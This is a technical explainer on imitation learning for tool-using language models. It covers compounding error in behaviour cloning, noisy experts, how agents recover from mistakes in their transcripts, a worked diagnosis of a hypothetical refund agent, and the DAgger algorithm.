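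A is better, since it fails in about 0.1% of conversations while B fails in 30%. But if conversations have 100 steps, A's loss on an unusual one is $100\times4.6=460$, which adds 0.46 to its average loss per conversation. B's average loss is 0.36, so training selects B. With 30-step conversations, A's average loss would be 0.14, and training would select A.

The log loss of a single recording can grow in proportion to its length, so a few long recordings to which the model assigns low probability may outweigh the rest of the data. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the squared Hellinger distance between clone and expert can be roughly $T\log W$ times the best candidate's, where $W$ is the largest ratio between the expert's probability for an action and a candidate's. In the example, $W$ is 100 and the factor is about 460. If a candidate gives zero probability to an action the expert occasionally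 takes, its loss is infinite, and training can reject it no matter how good it is otherwise.

The recordings contain enough information to prevent error from growing with the horizon. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a method that compares candidate policies on whole trajectories and limits how much any single recording can count. Its error is within a constant factor of the best candidate's at any horizon. But it has to test each candidate against its strongest alternative, which is impractical for large networks.

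Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that adds up separate losses for each step, whichever loss it uses, will on some task multiply the best candidate's error by a factor that grows at least in proportion to $T$. This holds even with unlimited data and also covers some methods that query the expert. However, the task they construct is extreme. Its best candidate differs from the expert by only $2^{-T}$, about one part in a billion at 30 steps, so the error remains negligible even when multiplied by $T$. The result for log loss matters more in practice because it also applies to larger mismatches.

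The answer depends heavily on how one measures the mismatch. Foster and colleagues had already shown that log loss avoids any dependence on $T$ if the mismatch is small by a stricter measure. That measure becomes very large when a candidate assigns a tiny probability to something the expert does, so candidate A would not be close to the annotators by this measure.

### When actions are continuous

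A robot's action is often a real number, such as a steering angle or the force on a joint. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a clone will almost never reproduce such a number exactly. If the expert steers 12.30 degrees and the clone steers 12.31, their actions differ. The chance of at least one such difference in a run is close to 1 however much data the clone was trained on, so Foster and colleagues' bound gives no useful guarantee here.

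One might hope that tiny errors do no harm in a forgiving system. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore consider systems in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when nobody is controlling the system and when the expert is. They assume that the expert is deterministic and smooth, meaning that small changes in the state lead to small changes in the action. They also require the clone to be smooth and to choose its action from the current state alone, with at most some random noise that doesn't depend on the state. In the worst case, the error of such a clone when it acts alone is at least a constant times

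$$1.05^{T}\times(\text{error on the expert's states}),$$

up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the clone is. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 4 at 30 steps, 130 at 100 and 17,000 at 200.

The proof involves two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each system settles down if left alone and stays steady under its own expert, but each expert's corrections would make the other system unstable. The recordings don't contain enough information to tell which system the clone will control.

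Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not match the recorded actions. A clone that does match them reacts to small deviations in a way that makes them grow exponentially in at least one of the two systems. If the learner knew how the system responded to its actions, it could rule out the policies that make the system unstable.

The result holds however the clone learns from the recordings, including by reinforcement learning, and even when the learner knows how the task is scored. A more complicated clone can avoid the exponential growth in error, such as one that commits to several actions at a time or whose randomness depends on the state. Plain cloning can also succeed if the recordings cover a wide enough range of states. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system itself is unstable, no method that uses only recordings can avoid exponential growth in the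 worst case.

They also simulated a system built to be difficult. Plain cloning with squared error drifted far from the expert's path. A clone that produced its actions with a diffusion model, which can represent complicated distributions, did better, and committing to four or eight actions at a time improved it further. But sending random commands or none at all eventually gave smaller errors than any of the trained policies, because the system settled on its own.

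### When the expert makes slips

The previous results compare the clone with the expert who made the recordings. A shop might want something better, such as a clone that acts as its annotators would if they never slipped. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study this goal. They assume that a clean expert $\pi^\star$ exists but that the recordings come from a noisy version of it:

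$$\pi^\star_\eta(a\mid s)=(1-\eta)\,\pi^\star(a\mid s)+\eta\,\nu(a\mid s).$$

At each step the recorded expert follows the clean policy with probability $1-\eta$, and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution $\nu$.

Ordinary cloning would learn the slips along with everything else. If the developer knows $\eta$ and $\nu$, a simple change to the loss prevents this:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\big[(1-\eta)\,\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)+\eta\,\nu(a_t\mid s_t)\big].$$

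The known noise is now part of the prediction, so the model $\pi_\theta$ doesn't have to account for it. Suppose the clean expert always acts the same way in the same state. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the clone then comes within a squared Hellinger distance $\varepsilon$ of the clean expert, up to constant factors, with

$$n\approx(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon}$$

recordings. Without slips, the first factor is 1 and the formula has the same form as Foster and colleagues' result. The table shows how much it multiplies the number of recordings otherwise.

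| Chance of a slip at each step | $T=3$ | $T=30$ | $T=200$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 2% | 1.1 | 1.9 | 59 |
| 5% | 1.3 | 5.2 | 32,000 |

This formula gives a sufficient number of recordings. Sriraman and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every method that uses only recordings needs a number that grows exponentially, with $T+1$ in the exponent instead of the formula's $T+2$.

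In the worst case, two candidate policies act identically until the last step, where one is right and the other wrong. A slip at any earlier step leads to a dead end, where the candidates again act identically. Only a recording with no slip before the last step can therefore show which candidate is the clean expert. At a slip rate of 2% per step, 56% of 30-step recordings meet this condition, compared with 1.8% of 200-step recordings.

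Choosing the clone's most probable action doesn't solve this problem, because it removes scattered mistakes only in states that enough recordings reach. Discarding every recording that contains a slip also requires many recordings. The shop would have to collect about 56 recordings of 200 steps for each one that reached the last step without a slip.

The dead end makes this example much harsher than many real tasks. If annotators notice and correct their mistakes, the rest of the recording still shows how to do the task, and far fewer recordings may be enough.

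### Asking a noisy expert

The exponential growth disappears if the learner can run its own policy and ask the noisy expert what to do in each state it reaches. The expert's answers still contain slips, but nobody acts on them, so a wrong answer at step 5 adds one bad training example without changing the rest of the run. In a recording, the same slip would change every later state.

Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed is at most about

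$$\frac{T^2\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2(1-\eta)^2},$$

where a round is one run by the learner with an answer for every state in it. For large enough $T$ this is far smaller than the exponential formula, but large enough can be very large. At a 2% slip rate and 200 steps, $T^2$ is 40,000 and the exponential factor is only 59. This guarantee alone therefore gives the shop no reason to prefer asking.

A second result makes a better case. It applies when the clean expert always acts the same way in the same state, and the learner doesn't need to know the slip rate or the noise distribution. If the slip rate is at most $\alpha$ and no single action receives more than a share $\rho$ of the slips, the number of rounds needed is about

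$$\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon\,\big(1-\alpha(1+\rho)\big)^2}.$$

This formula does not contain $T$. At a 2% slip rate with widely scattered slips, the noise multiplies the number of rounds by only 1.04, compared with 59 for 200-step recordings.

The result requires $\alpha(1+\rho)<1$, or equivalently $1-\alpha>\alpha\rho$. This condition guarantees that the right action is more common than any single mistake, which a vote among annotators also requires. When most annotators make the same mistake, the condition fails, and asking them more questions won't reveal the better policy.

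The noisy-expert model connects the two assumptions behind behaviour cloning. If the expert never slips, and Foster and colleagues' other assumptions hold, good recordings are enough and the clone's own mistakes don't cause extra growth in error. Once the expert slips, the recordings may no longer show what a good expert would do late in a long task. An imperfect expert can therefore leave the recordings short of the states that a good clone would reach. If the shop only wants a clone that slips as often as its annotators, Foster and colleagues' guarantee for experts who vary still applies.

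### Experiments with noisy teachers

Sriraman and colleagues first tested their theory on arithmetic. A small language model had to add 31 digits between 0 and 6, writing the running total after each one and keeping only the remainder after division by 7. The noisy expert had a 20% chance of writing a random digit at each step, and after its first wrong total, everything it wrote was random. About 0.3% of its recordings were entirely correct.

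Cloning failed to learn the task from 3 million recordings of the noisy expert. Another model reached perfect accuracy by writing its own totals, always choosing its most probable digit, and learning from the noisy expert's response at each step. With a noise-free expert, cloning worked well and learned fastest, as Foster and colleagues' theory would suggest.

Standard on-policy distillation also trains the model on its own attempts, but lets it sample its digits at random. It failed with the noisy expert too, because the model's sampling introduced wrong totals and, by design, the expert's answers after a wrong total were useless. Asking the expert about the learner's states helped only when the learner stayed in states where the expert's answers were useful.

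Shorter sums and lower noise rates made cloning less likely to fail. In some intermediate cases, though, a little noise helped cloning, possibly because the recordings covered a wider range of situations.

The second test used GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. A 1-billion-parameter model taught a 270-million-parameter model that initially answered 9% correctly. The teacher answered 60% correctly at a temperature of 1. For the noisy version, the researchers raised the teacher's temperature to 4, at which it often produced meaningless characters and got every answer wrong.

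With the noisy teacher, both cloning and standard on-policy distillation reduced the student's accuracy to about zero. Students that always chose their own most probable token, however, rose above 9% accuracy. The teacher could help even though it had no correct answers, because raising the temperature doesn't change which token is most likely, so its responses to sensible text still contained some information.

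Even when the teacher sampled at a temperature of 1, every method that used the student's own attempts did much better than cloning, and the best reached about 40%. The student was much smaller than the teacher and probably couldn't represent the teacher's policy, so these results may reflect misspecification more than noise.

Both tests used artificial noise that is much more destructive than an annotator's occasional slip. They show that the mechanism in the proofs can occur in trained networks, but not how much it affects cloning from human recordings.

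### Which assumptions hold for tool calls?

The table compares the assumptions with the situation of a language model that calls tools.

| Assumption | Possible growth with $T$ if it fails | Does it hold for tool calls? |
|---|---|---|
| Same parameters at every step | An extra factor of $T$ | Yes, one network chooses every token |
| Total reward has a fixed limit | An extra factor of $T$ or more | Yes, if the whole task simply passes or fails |
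| Actions are discrete | Exponential for simple policies | Yes, for text |
| The model can represent the expert | A factor of about $T$ in squared distance | Often doubtful |
| The recorded expert is the one to match | Exponential | No, if the aim is to remove annotators' slips |

The result for continuous actions is therefore the least relevant of the three. Mouse coordinates are a borderline case, but a click anywhere on the correct button usually has the same effect, so a small error in position disappears instead of growing.

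Misspecification and noise are both plausible explanations, and they can occur together. Sriraman and colleagues argue that misspecification can't fully explain the weaknesses of cloning. Developers have found that training on a student's own attempts beats cloning even when teacher and student share an architecture, which should allow the student to represent the teacher.

The likely effect of slips depends heavily on task length. At a 2% slip rate, the exponential factor would be about 1.2 for Yuan and colleagues' six-call demonstrations and 1.5 for OpenCUA's human recordings of about 19 steps. In both cases, collecting more recordings would be cheaper than arranging for an expert to answer questions. At 200 steps, the factor would be 59, and the expert could easily become the cheaper option.

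A developer can roughly estimate this factor without deciding whether a step is a token or a complete call. The chance that a recording contains no slips is $(1-\eta)^T$, so the factor is approximately 1 divided by the share of flawless recordings. The factor is about 2 if half the recordings are flawless, and about 50 if one in 50 is. This worst-case estimate assumes that nothing useful follows a slip.

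## Do language models that use tools fail in the same way?

Language models that use tools fail only partly in the same way as the cars and robots for which researchers developed the theory of compounding error. The models differ from them in several ways, one of which makes mistakes more dangerous.

That difference is the transcript, which keeps every wrong call. A camera image shows where a car is now, so a driver who swerves and then returns to the middle of the road sees the same view as before. Suppose the shop's clone asks for a refund on order 4471 instead of 4417, gets an error message and then makes the right call. The shop ends up exactly as it should be, but the wrong call stays in the state until the task is over. Strictly speaking, the clone can never return to a state that the expert visited and can only reach states that resemble one.

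The other differences help. Tools often return an error message, which can show what went wrong and how to fix it. Actions are discrete, so tiny errors like those in a steering angle don't add up. The clone also starts from a model that has already learned to predict a vast amount of text, in a stage called *pretraining*. That text will have included many error messages and examples of people dealing with them, so a state missing from the annotators' demonstrations may still be familiar to the model.

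### The debate about exposure bias

Researchers argued about the same problem before language models used tools. A text model learns to predict the next word of passages that people wrote, but when it generates text, it continues passages that it wrote itself. This mismatch is called *exposure bias*, and it is policy-induced shift with words as the actions. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) traces the concern to papers by Bengio and colleagues (2015) and Ranzato and colleagues (2016). Researchers feared that errors would accumulate and make the text steadily worse. Many new training methods followed, but few people had measured how serious the problem was.

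Tianxing He and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia and had it continue passages written by people and passages it had written itself. If errors accumulate, the model should write much better after a human passage than after its own, and the gap should grow with the length of the passage. With passages of 20 to 60 words, switching to human text changed the scores for quality and diversity by less than 1%, and the difference showed little sign of growing with length. Even shuffling the words of the human passages lowered quality by only about 6% to 10%, so the model could evidently recover from damaged text.

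Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, found the opposite. Errors did accumulate and make generated text worse, and perplexity, the standard measure of a text model, failed to capture this. Perplexity is calculated from the log loss on recorded text, so, like a test of the shop's clone on the annotators' transcripts, it misses errors that build up when the model continues from its own output.

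Neither result settles whether models that use tools fail in the same way. In open-ended writing, a model can produce an odd sentence and still end up with a plausible article. But if a model using tools issues a wrong refund, writing a fluent email afterwards doesn't reverse it.

### Do past mistakes cause new ones?

A model may make more errors late in a task for reasons other than its earlier errors. Long transcripts are harder to use whatever they contain, and a hard task can cause errors both early and late. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by controlling the history the model was given.

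Each model received a list of common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to add that word's value to a running total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so one mistake did not make every later turn count as wrong.

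Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than on the first turn even when the history was fully correct, which shows the effect of length. It fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*.

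Larger models lost less accuracy as tasks got longer. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct, but they too got worse as the history filled with errors. This may be because the models learned to produce likely continuations, and a history full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

With thinking enabled, however, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. In this mode, the models write out their reasoning before each answer, which they learned to do through reinforcement learning. That training may have taught them to complete the task rather than produce a likely continuation. Alternatively, they may have approached each turn afresh because the transcript no longer contained their earlier reasoning. The experiment doesn't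 separate these explanations, but prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not stop earlier errors from lowering their accuracy.

Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, ran a similar test with an environment, ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks in text. The model, Qwen3-8B, succeeded in 40.1% of runs without failed actions, but in only 6.7% of runs where failed actions and their error messages filled at least 40% of the transcript. Hard tasks could explain much of that difference, so Wang and colleagues paused runs partway through and inserted failed actions that had changed nothing in the simulated house. In other copies of the same runs, they inserted neutral turns of equal length. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points.

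| Turns inserted | Point in the run | Failed actions | Neutral turns | Extra loss from failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One quarter | −4.7 | −0.9 | 3.8 |
| 1 | Halfway | −4.3 | −2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | One quarter | −5.7 | −3.8 | 1.9 |
| 2 | Halfway | −6.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | One quarter | −8.2 | −5.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Halfway | −8.8 | −5.9 | 2.9 |

A recorded failure lowered later success by only two to four points more than neutral text did. Once the effect of length was removed, three failures lowered success no more than one did. The penalty therefore looks modest and fixed rather than compounding, but the test included at most three failures, so the penalty could still grow over longer histories.

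One way a recorded failure can do harm is that the model copies it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. When the models chose among four candidate calls, their probability of choosing the one that had just failed rose from 0.06 to 0.54 once the failure was in the transcript. About 83% of the effect came from the call's text, and very little from the error message. Replacing the text with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect, but telling the models not to repeat the call didn't help. The effect weakened as model size increased, so it is probably smaller in the much larger models in current products.

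Most of the models in these experiments had gone through several kinds of training, so the results show how language models respond to mistakes in their history, but not how much of that response comes from behaviour cloning.

### Mistakes that remain in the world

In the running-total task, nothing existed outside the transcript, so correcting the transcript corrected every error. Tools also change databases and files, and editing the transcript doesn't reverse those changes. For example, if a developer deletes a mistaken €180 refund from the transcript, the customer still has the money.

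In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) separated the record of a mistake from its effects. They saved 319 points where an agent had just entered a wrong value in a plan, such as a weekly menu. Two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then continued from each point with different versions of the transcript.

With the original transcript, the models got 50% of the next few entries right, counting the wrong one if it was among them. A note that described the mistake and gave the correct value raised this to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. Another version of the transcript falsely showed that the agent had already entered the correct value, which lowered the score to 44% even though the transcript now contained that value. The models may have treated that entry as finished.

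A second experiment used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, and changed the receipt for a single database operation. Accurate receipts led to more completed tasks, even when they reported a failure. When the operation had not taken effect, the completion rate was 45% with a receipt reporting failure and 28% with one reporting success. When the operation had taken effect, the rate was 38% with the failure receipt and 49% with the success receipt.

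A wrong value can also spread without causing any new mistakes. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a long series of records and number each one. Without reasoning, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one number in the model's history to ten more than the true count. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the correct count preceded every later message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps.

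The model made no new errors in those 20 runs by Sinha and colleagues' measure, because each number was correct given the one before. The shop might care more about the result than about whether the errors were new. If the clone records the wrong refund amount once and copies it correctly for 20 customers, all 20 get the wrong refund. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes similar failures in which agents reuse faulty tables, files and code as though they were correct.

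### How often agents recover

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,403 errors in recorded runs of agents doing desktop and web tasks. Without outside help, agents fixed 54.8% of their errors on the desktop tasks and 32.8% on the web tasks. Half of the recoveries took at most two steps on the desktop and three on the web, though the slowest took 78. The web recordings came from a different agent and contained no screenshots, so the lower recovery rate on the web may not be due to the websites themselves. On the desktop, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%.

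Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Easier tasks probably explain part of this gap. Still, fixing some errors seems to have helped little if another remained.

These rates fall between the two extremes in the earlier calculation, where a clone either returned to the path at once or never did. They suggest that agents can recover from many errors in tool use, and that the growth in loss depends mainly on the minority they fail to fix.

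Models that reason can still fail to recover from their mistakes. In the planning problems of *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that reasoned one step at a time rarely recovered from an early wrong choice, while agents that looked several steps ahead consistently recovered. Reasoning may keep a model from imitating its own wrong answers without helping it recover from a bad plan.

The apparent source of a mistake also affects whether a model points it out. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that models rarely rejected a false claim in their own reasoning, but rejected the same claim much more often when a label attributed it to a user or a tool. Changing the label did not make their final answers more accurate, because the models often worked out the right answer even when they didn't mention the mistake.

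### Where compounding is only assumed

Some papers offer compounding error as an explanation without testing it. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) compared ways of turning questions about source code into database-style queries. With the largest Qwen model, an agent that made several tool calls answered 25.0% of the questions correctly, while a version that filled in a single structured form answered 58.3%. The paper points out that at 90% accuracy per step, an agent taking 4.8 steps would succeed about 59% of the time.

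Narasimhan acknowledges that this explanation is "structural rather than experimentally isolated". The 90% figure is illustrative rather than measured, and it implies a success rate more than twice the agent's. The agent also got stuck in loops and sometimes misreported correct results, so errors at a constant rate are only one possible explanation.

*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) uses published results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. One coding agent solved 76.1% of the problems on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If attempts were independent, three attempts would have solved 98.6%. Yang attributes the shortfall to failed attempts that stay in the transcript, and calculates that they raise the error rate per step about sevenfold.

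The calculation fits the data almost perfectly, but only because Yang chose the second error rate to reproduce the 81.2%. A simpler explanation is that the problems left after one attempt are the hard ones. The paper's results for two other agents support this. These agents started afresh on every attempt, so their transcripts contained no earlier failures. They solved 49.5% and 44.1% of the problems within five attempts, but would have solved 86.7% and 79.0% if the attempts had been independent. Yang attributes this even larger shortfall to differences in difficulty, which could also explain much of the original result.

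### Unfamiliar tools, websites and rules

A clone can also fail without making an earlier mistake if its environment has changed since the demonstrations were recorded. Researchers usually measure the effect of this environment shift by leaving some tools or websites out of training and testing the clone on them. An unfamiliar website may also be harder than those in training, so a fair test requires comparing the clone's success rate with that of an expert, or of a clone trained on that site.

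Changes in the rules are easier to control. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. Other tests changed the colour of the cards or moved the routes from New York to other cities.

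The researchers started with an 11-billion-parameter model that had already had some supervised fine-tuning. They then gave it either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows percentage scores under the changed conditions.

| Change from training to test | Starting model | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
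| Card values, in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, in images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Type of direction, in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Type of direction, in images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Black cards to red | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New York to other cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Further fine-tuning made the model worse in every case, and reinforcement learning made it better. The prompt stated the rules each time, so the fine-tuned model had the information it needed. But every training example had followed a single rule, so a model could predict them all without using the rules in the prompt. The shop's clone could fail in the same way. If every demonstration used a 30-day limit on refunds, the clone might keep applying that limit after the shop's instructions changed it to 14 days.

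Two tasks and one model are not enough to establish the general claim in the paper's title. The advantage of reinforcement learning depended on how much feedback the model received. In the card game, it improved performance under the new rule by 5.99 points when the model could make up to ten attempts with a checker's response after each, but by only 0.48 points with a single check. Fine-tuning was still necessary, because without it the model's answers rambled so much that reinforcement learning failed to improve it. After too much fine-tuning, however, reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the new rule.

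*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) argues that the training data are part of the problem, and that filtering them can narrow the gap for models that handle images and text. It also cites evidence that small models fine-tuned on a stronger model's outputs can reason better than those trained with reinforcement learning. If the data are part of the problem, the shop might get a more adaptable clone by recording demonstrations under several refund limits, because the written rule would then help predict the annotators' actions. Neither paper shows how well a clone would handle an unfamiliar tool.

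Even a change that seems irrelevant can cause errors. In Serval's counting task, the model miscounted in all 20 runs when a block of irrelevant text came before each message, although it had never miscounted without the text. A shop could cause a similar problem by adding a long notice to every tool result.

### Finding the fault in the shop's agent

Suppose the shop's clone fails more often than the developer expected at a ten-step job that involves refunding several customers. Three comparisons can narrow down the cause. The developer should run them in a copy of the shop where no real money moves. The results below are invented.

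To compare the expert with the clone, annotators and the clone attempt the same new jobs, and a program checks whether the right customers received the right amounts. The annotators succeed in 92% of jobs and the clone in 70%. Better copying could therefore raise the clone's success rate by up to 22 percentage points, but gaining the remaining 8 would require better demonstrations or one of the methods for improving on them.

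**Compare accuracy on recorded states with success in rollouts.** The developer gives the clone transcripts that it did not see in training, and finds that it disagrees with the annotators at 1% of steps. Over ten steps, the chance of leaving the annotators' path is at most 10%. A job can only pass or fail, so leaving the path can explain at most 10 of the 22 points, however badly the clone behaves afterwards. At least 12 points must come from a difference between the recordings and the live shop. (This limit is exact only if the annotators always act the same way in the same state. If several calls are equally good, it is a rough guide.)

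The developer looks for such a difference and finds that the shop began requiring a reason code for refunds after the recordings were made. When the developer restores the old refund form in the copy, the clone succeeds in 84% of jobs. The remaining gap of 8 points is small enough that the clone's own departures from the path could explain it.

**The shop can compare success with and without an early mistake.** *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a convenient way to introduce one. A program intercepts the agent's first tool call before it runs and replaces an important argument with a wrong but valid value, such as a different city. The agent then sees the result of the altered call. The shop can alter the first refund in the same way, and add versions that separate the effects of length, a recorded failure and a real change in the shop. In each version, an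 annotator also takes over some of the runs right after the change.

| What happens early in the job | Clone continues | Annotator takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 84% | 92% |
| An extra, harmless lookup | 83% | 92% |
| A rejected refund call of the same length, with its error message | 80% | 92% |
| A refund of €180 goes through instead of €18 | 35% | 85% |

In this example, a recorded failure lowers the clone's success rate by only three points more than a harmless lookup does. The wrong refund does far more damage, but annotators can usually repair it, so the clone needs to learn how to recover. If the annotators had also succeeded only 35% of the time, the shop would do better to prevent the mistake, for instance by making the refund tool reject amounts above the price of the order.

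The developer should also read the runs that failed after the wrong refund. *SSCBench* (2026) warns that two runs can have the same injected fault and the same outcome even though the agent saw different information after the fault. A clone that saw a receipt for €180 and carried on has a different problem from one whose tools never showed the amount. This method leaves the clone's original €18 call in the transcript, so it tests whether the clone notices a wrong result. To test how the clone responds to a mistake that appears to be its own, the developer must change the recorded call too.

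A few dozen runs of each version would be enough to detect the damage from the wrong refund. Detecting the three-point effect of a recorded failure would take nearly 3,000 runs of each version, or somewhat fewer if the developer compares results job by job.

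## How can an expert correct the states that the learner reaches?

In the invented test of the shop's agent, annotators could usually repair a wrong refund, but the clone could not. Ordinary demonstrations contain few such repairs. A direct remedy is to let the clone act and ask an annotator what to do in each state it reaches. Ross and colleagues introduced a training method based on this idea, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in 2011.

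### The DAgger algorithm

1. Train a first clone on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Run the current clone and save every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action they would take in each of those states.
4. Add these answers to all the data collected so far, and train a new clone on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for $N$ rounds, then test the clones and keep the best one.

In the simplest version, the run follows the clone's own actions rather than the expert's answers from step 3, so it continues into whatever states the clone's mistakes lead to.

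Suppose the shop runs its clone in a copy of the shop, on the request about the broken mug in order 4417. The table shows one run from each of two rounds. Each state also includes everything above it in the same run.

| Round | Latest item in the transcript | Clone's action | Annotator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer's message | `look_up_order(4471)` | `look_up_order(4417)` |
| 1 | "No such order" | `look_up_order(4471)` | `look_up_order(4417)` |
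| 1 | "No such order" again | Email saying the order doesn't exist | `look_up_order(4417)` |
| 2 | Customer's message | `look_up_order(4471)` | `look_up_order(4417)` |
| 2 | "No such order" | `look_up_order(4417)` | The same |
| 2 | Order details | `issue_refund(4417, 18.00)` | The same |
| 2 | "Refund accepted" | `issue_refund(4417, 18.00)` | Email confirming the refund |
| 2 | "Already refunded" | Email saying the refund failed | Email confirming the refund |

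The first round produces two examples of how to respond to an error message, which the demonstrations lacked. After retraining, the clone still mistypes the order number but corrects it. It then reaches a step that the first clone never reached and makes a new mistake there, which is why one round is rarely enough.

The second run contains no example of two identical errors in a row. If the shop trained the next clone only on the latest answers, that clone could lose the ability to escape the loop. Training on all the data stops successive clones from alternating between old and new mistakes.

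Early clones can be so poor that they spend most of a run in states that a better clone would never reach. DAgger therefore has an optional mixing weight, $\beta_i$. At each step of round $i$, the system carries out the expert's action with probability $\beta_i$ and the clone's action otherwise:

$$\pi_i=\beta_i\,\pi_E+(1-\beta_i)\,\hat\pi_i.$$

Usually $\beta_1=1$, so the first round consists of ordinary demonstrations. After that, $\beta$ can drop straight to zero or shrink gradually, for example by half each round. Its average over all rounds must approach zero, because the finished clone must act without the expert's help.

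### Why the loss grows only in proportion to length

The proof treats DAgger as a case of *online learning*, the study of repeated prediction when each round's examples may depend on what the learner did before. In round $i$, the learner commits to a policy $\hat\pi_i$ and then finds out that policy's error rate $\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)$ in the states it reached. Let $\epsilon_N$ be the lowest average error rate that any single policy could have achieved on the states collected over all $N$ rounds. The learner's average *regret*, $\gamma_N$, is its own average error rate minus $\epsilon_N$. A *no-regret* method's average regret shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

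With no mixing after the first round, and ignoring that round's small contribution, the argument is short:

$$\min_i \ell_i(\hat\pi_i)\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\hat\pi_i)\;=\;\epsilon_N+\gamma_N.$$

The best policy in the sequence can't be worse than the average, and the average exceeds $\epsilon_N$ only by the regret. At least one of the policies therefore has a low error rate in the states it reaches itself, which is exactly what a test on recordings can't establish. Let $J$ again be the average total cost, so that lower is better, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The earlier bound based on recoverability then gives

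$$J(\text{DAgger})\;\le\;J(\text{expert})+uT\epsilon_N+O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ stands for a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the task.

The theorem requires a training loss that is at least as large as the error rate, bounded, and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point). Strong convexity holds for some linear models but generally not for neural networks, so the theorem gives a reason to try the method on language models but doesn't guarantee that it will work. The proof also needs about $uT$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, with unlimited runs in each, or on the order of $u^2T^2$ rounds with only a few runs in each. For a 30-step task with $u=1$, that is roughly 30 or 900 rounds, leaving out constants.

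Another weakness is that $\epsilon_N$ depends on which states DAgger happened to collect. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) shows how this can go wrong, using an example with three forks and a learner that can only always turn left or always turn right. Always turning left is the better policy, and the expert turns left at the first fork. But anyone who ends up on the right-hand side should keep turning right.

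Suppose the first few demonstrations come mostly from the right-hand side, where chance sometimes sends the expert. The learner then starts by always turning right. On every run the expert answers "left, right, right", so "right" remains the majority answer and more rounds of DAgger never change the policy. Ordinary cloning with enough demonstrations would find the better policy. DAgger's guarantee still holds, because always turning right is the best fit to the states it collected. This bad start quickly becomes less likely with more initial demonstrations, and a more flexible model could learn both sides.

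### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space. A person supplied the correct steering for images of the game, and a linear model learned to predict the steering from the images. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. As in the racing game that Bagnell describes, more laps of the person's driving didn't help the plain clone, which kept falling off the track. DAgger's policy almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

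In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could see the game's internal state and calculate the results of its actions. It always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The plain clone often got stuck against an obstacle, a position the expert had never been in. More demonstrations didn't help, but DAgger collected examples from those positions and learned to get free. After 20 rounds, it travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300. Halving $\beta$ each round worked slightly better than dropping it to zero after the first round (3,030 against 2,980), perhaps because the expert's occasional jumps freed Mario and led to more varied states.

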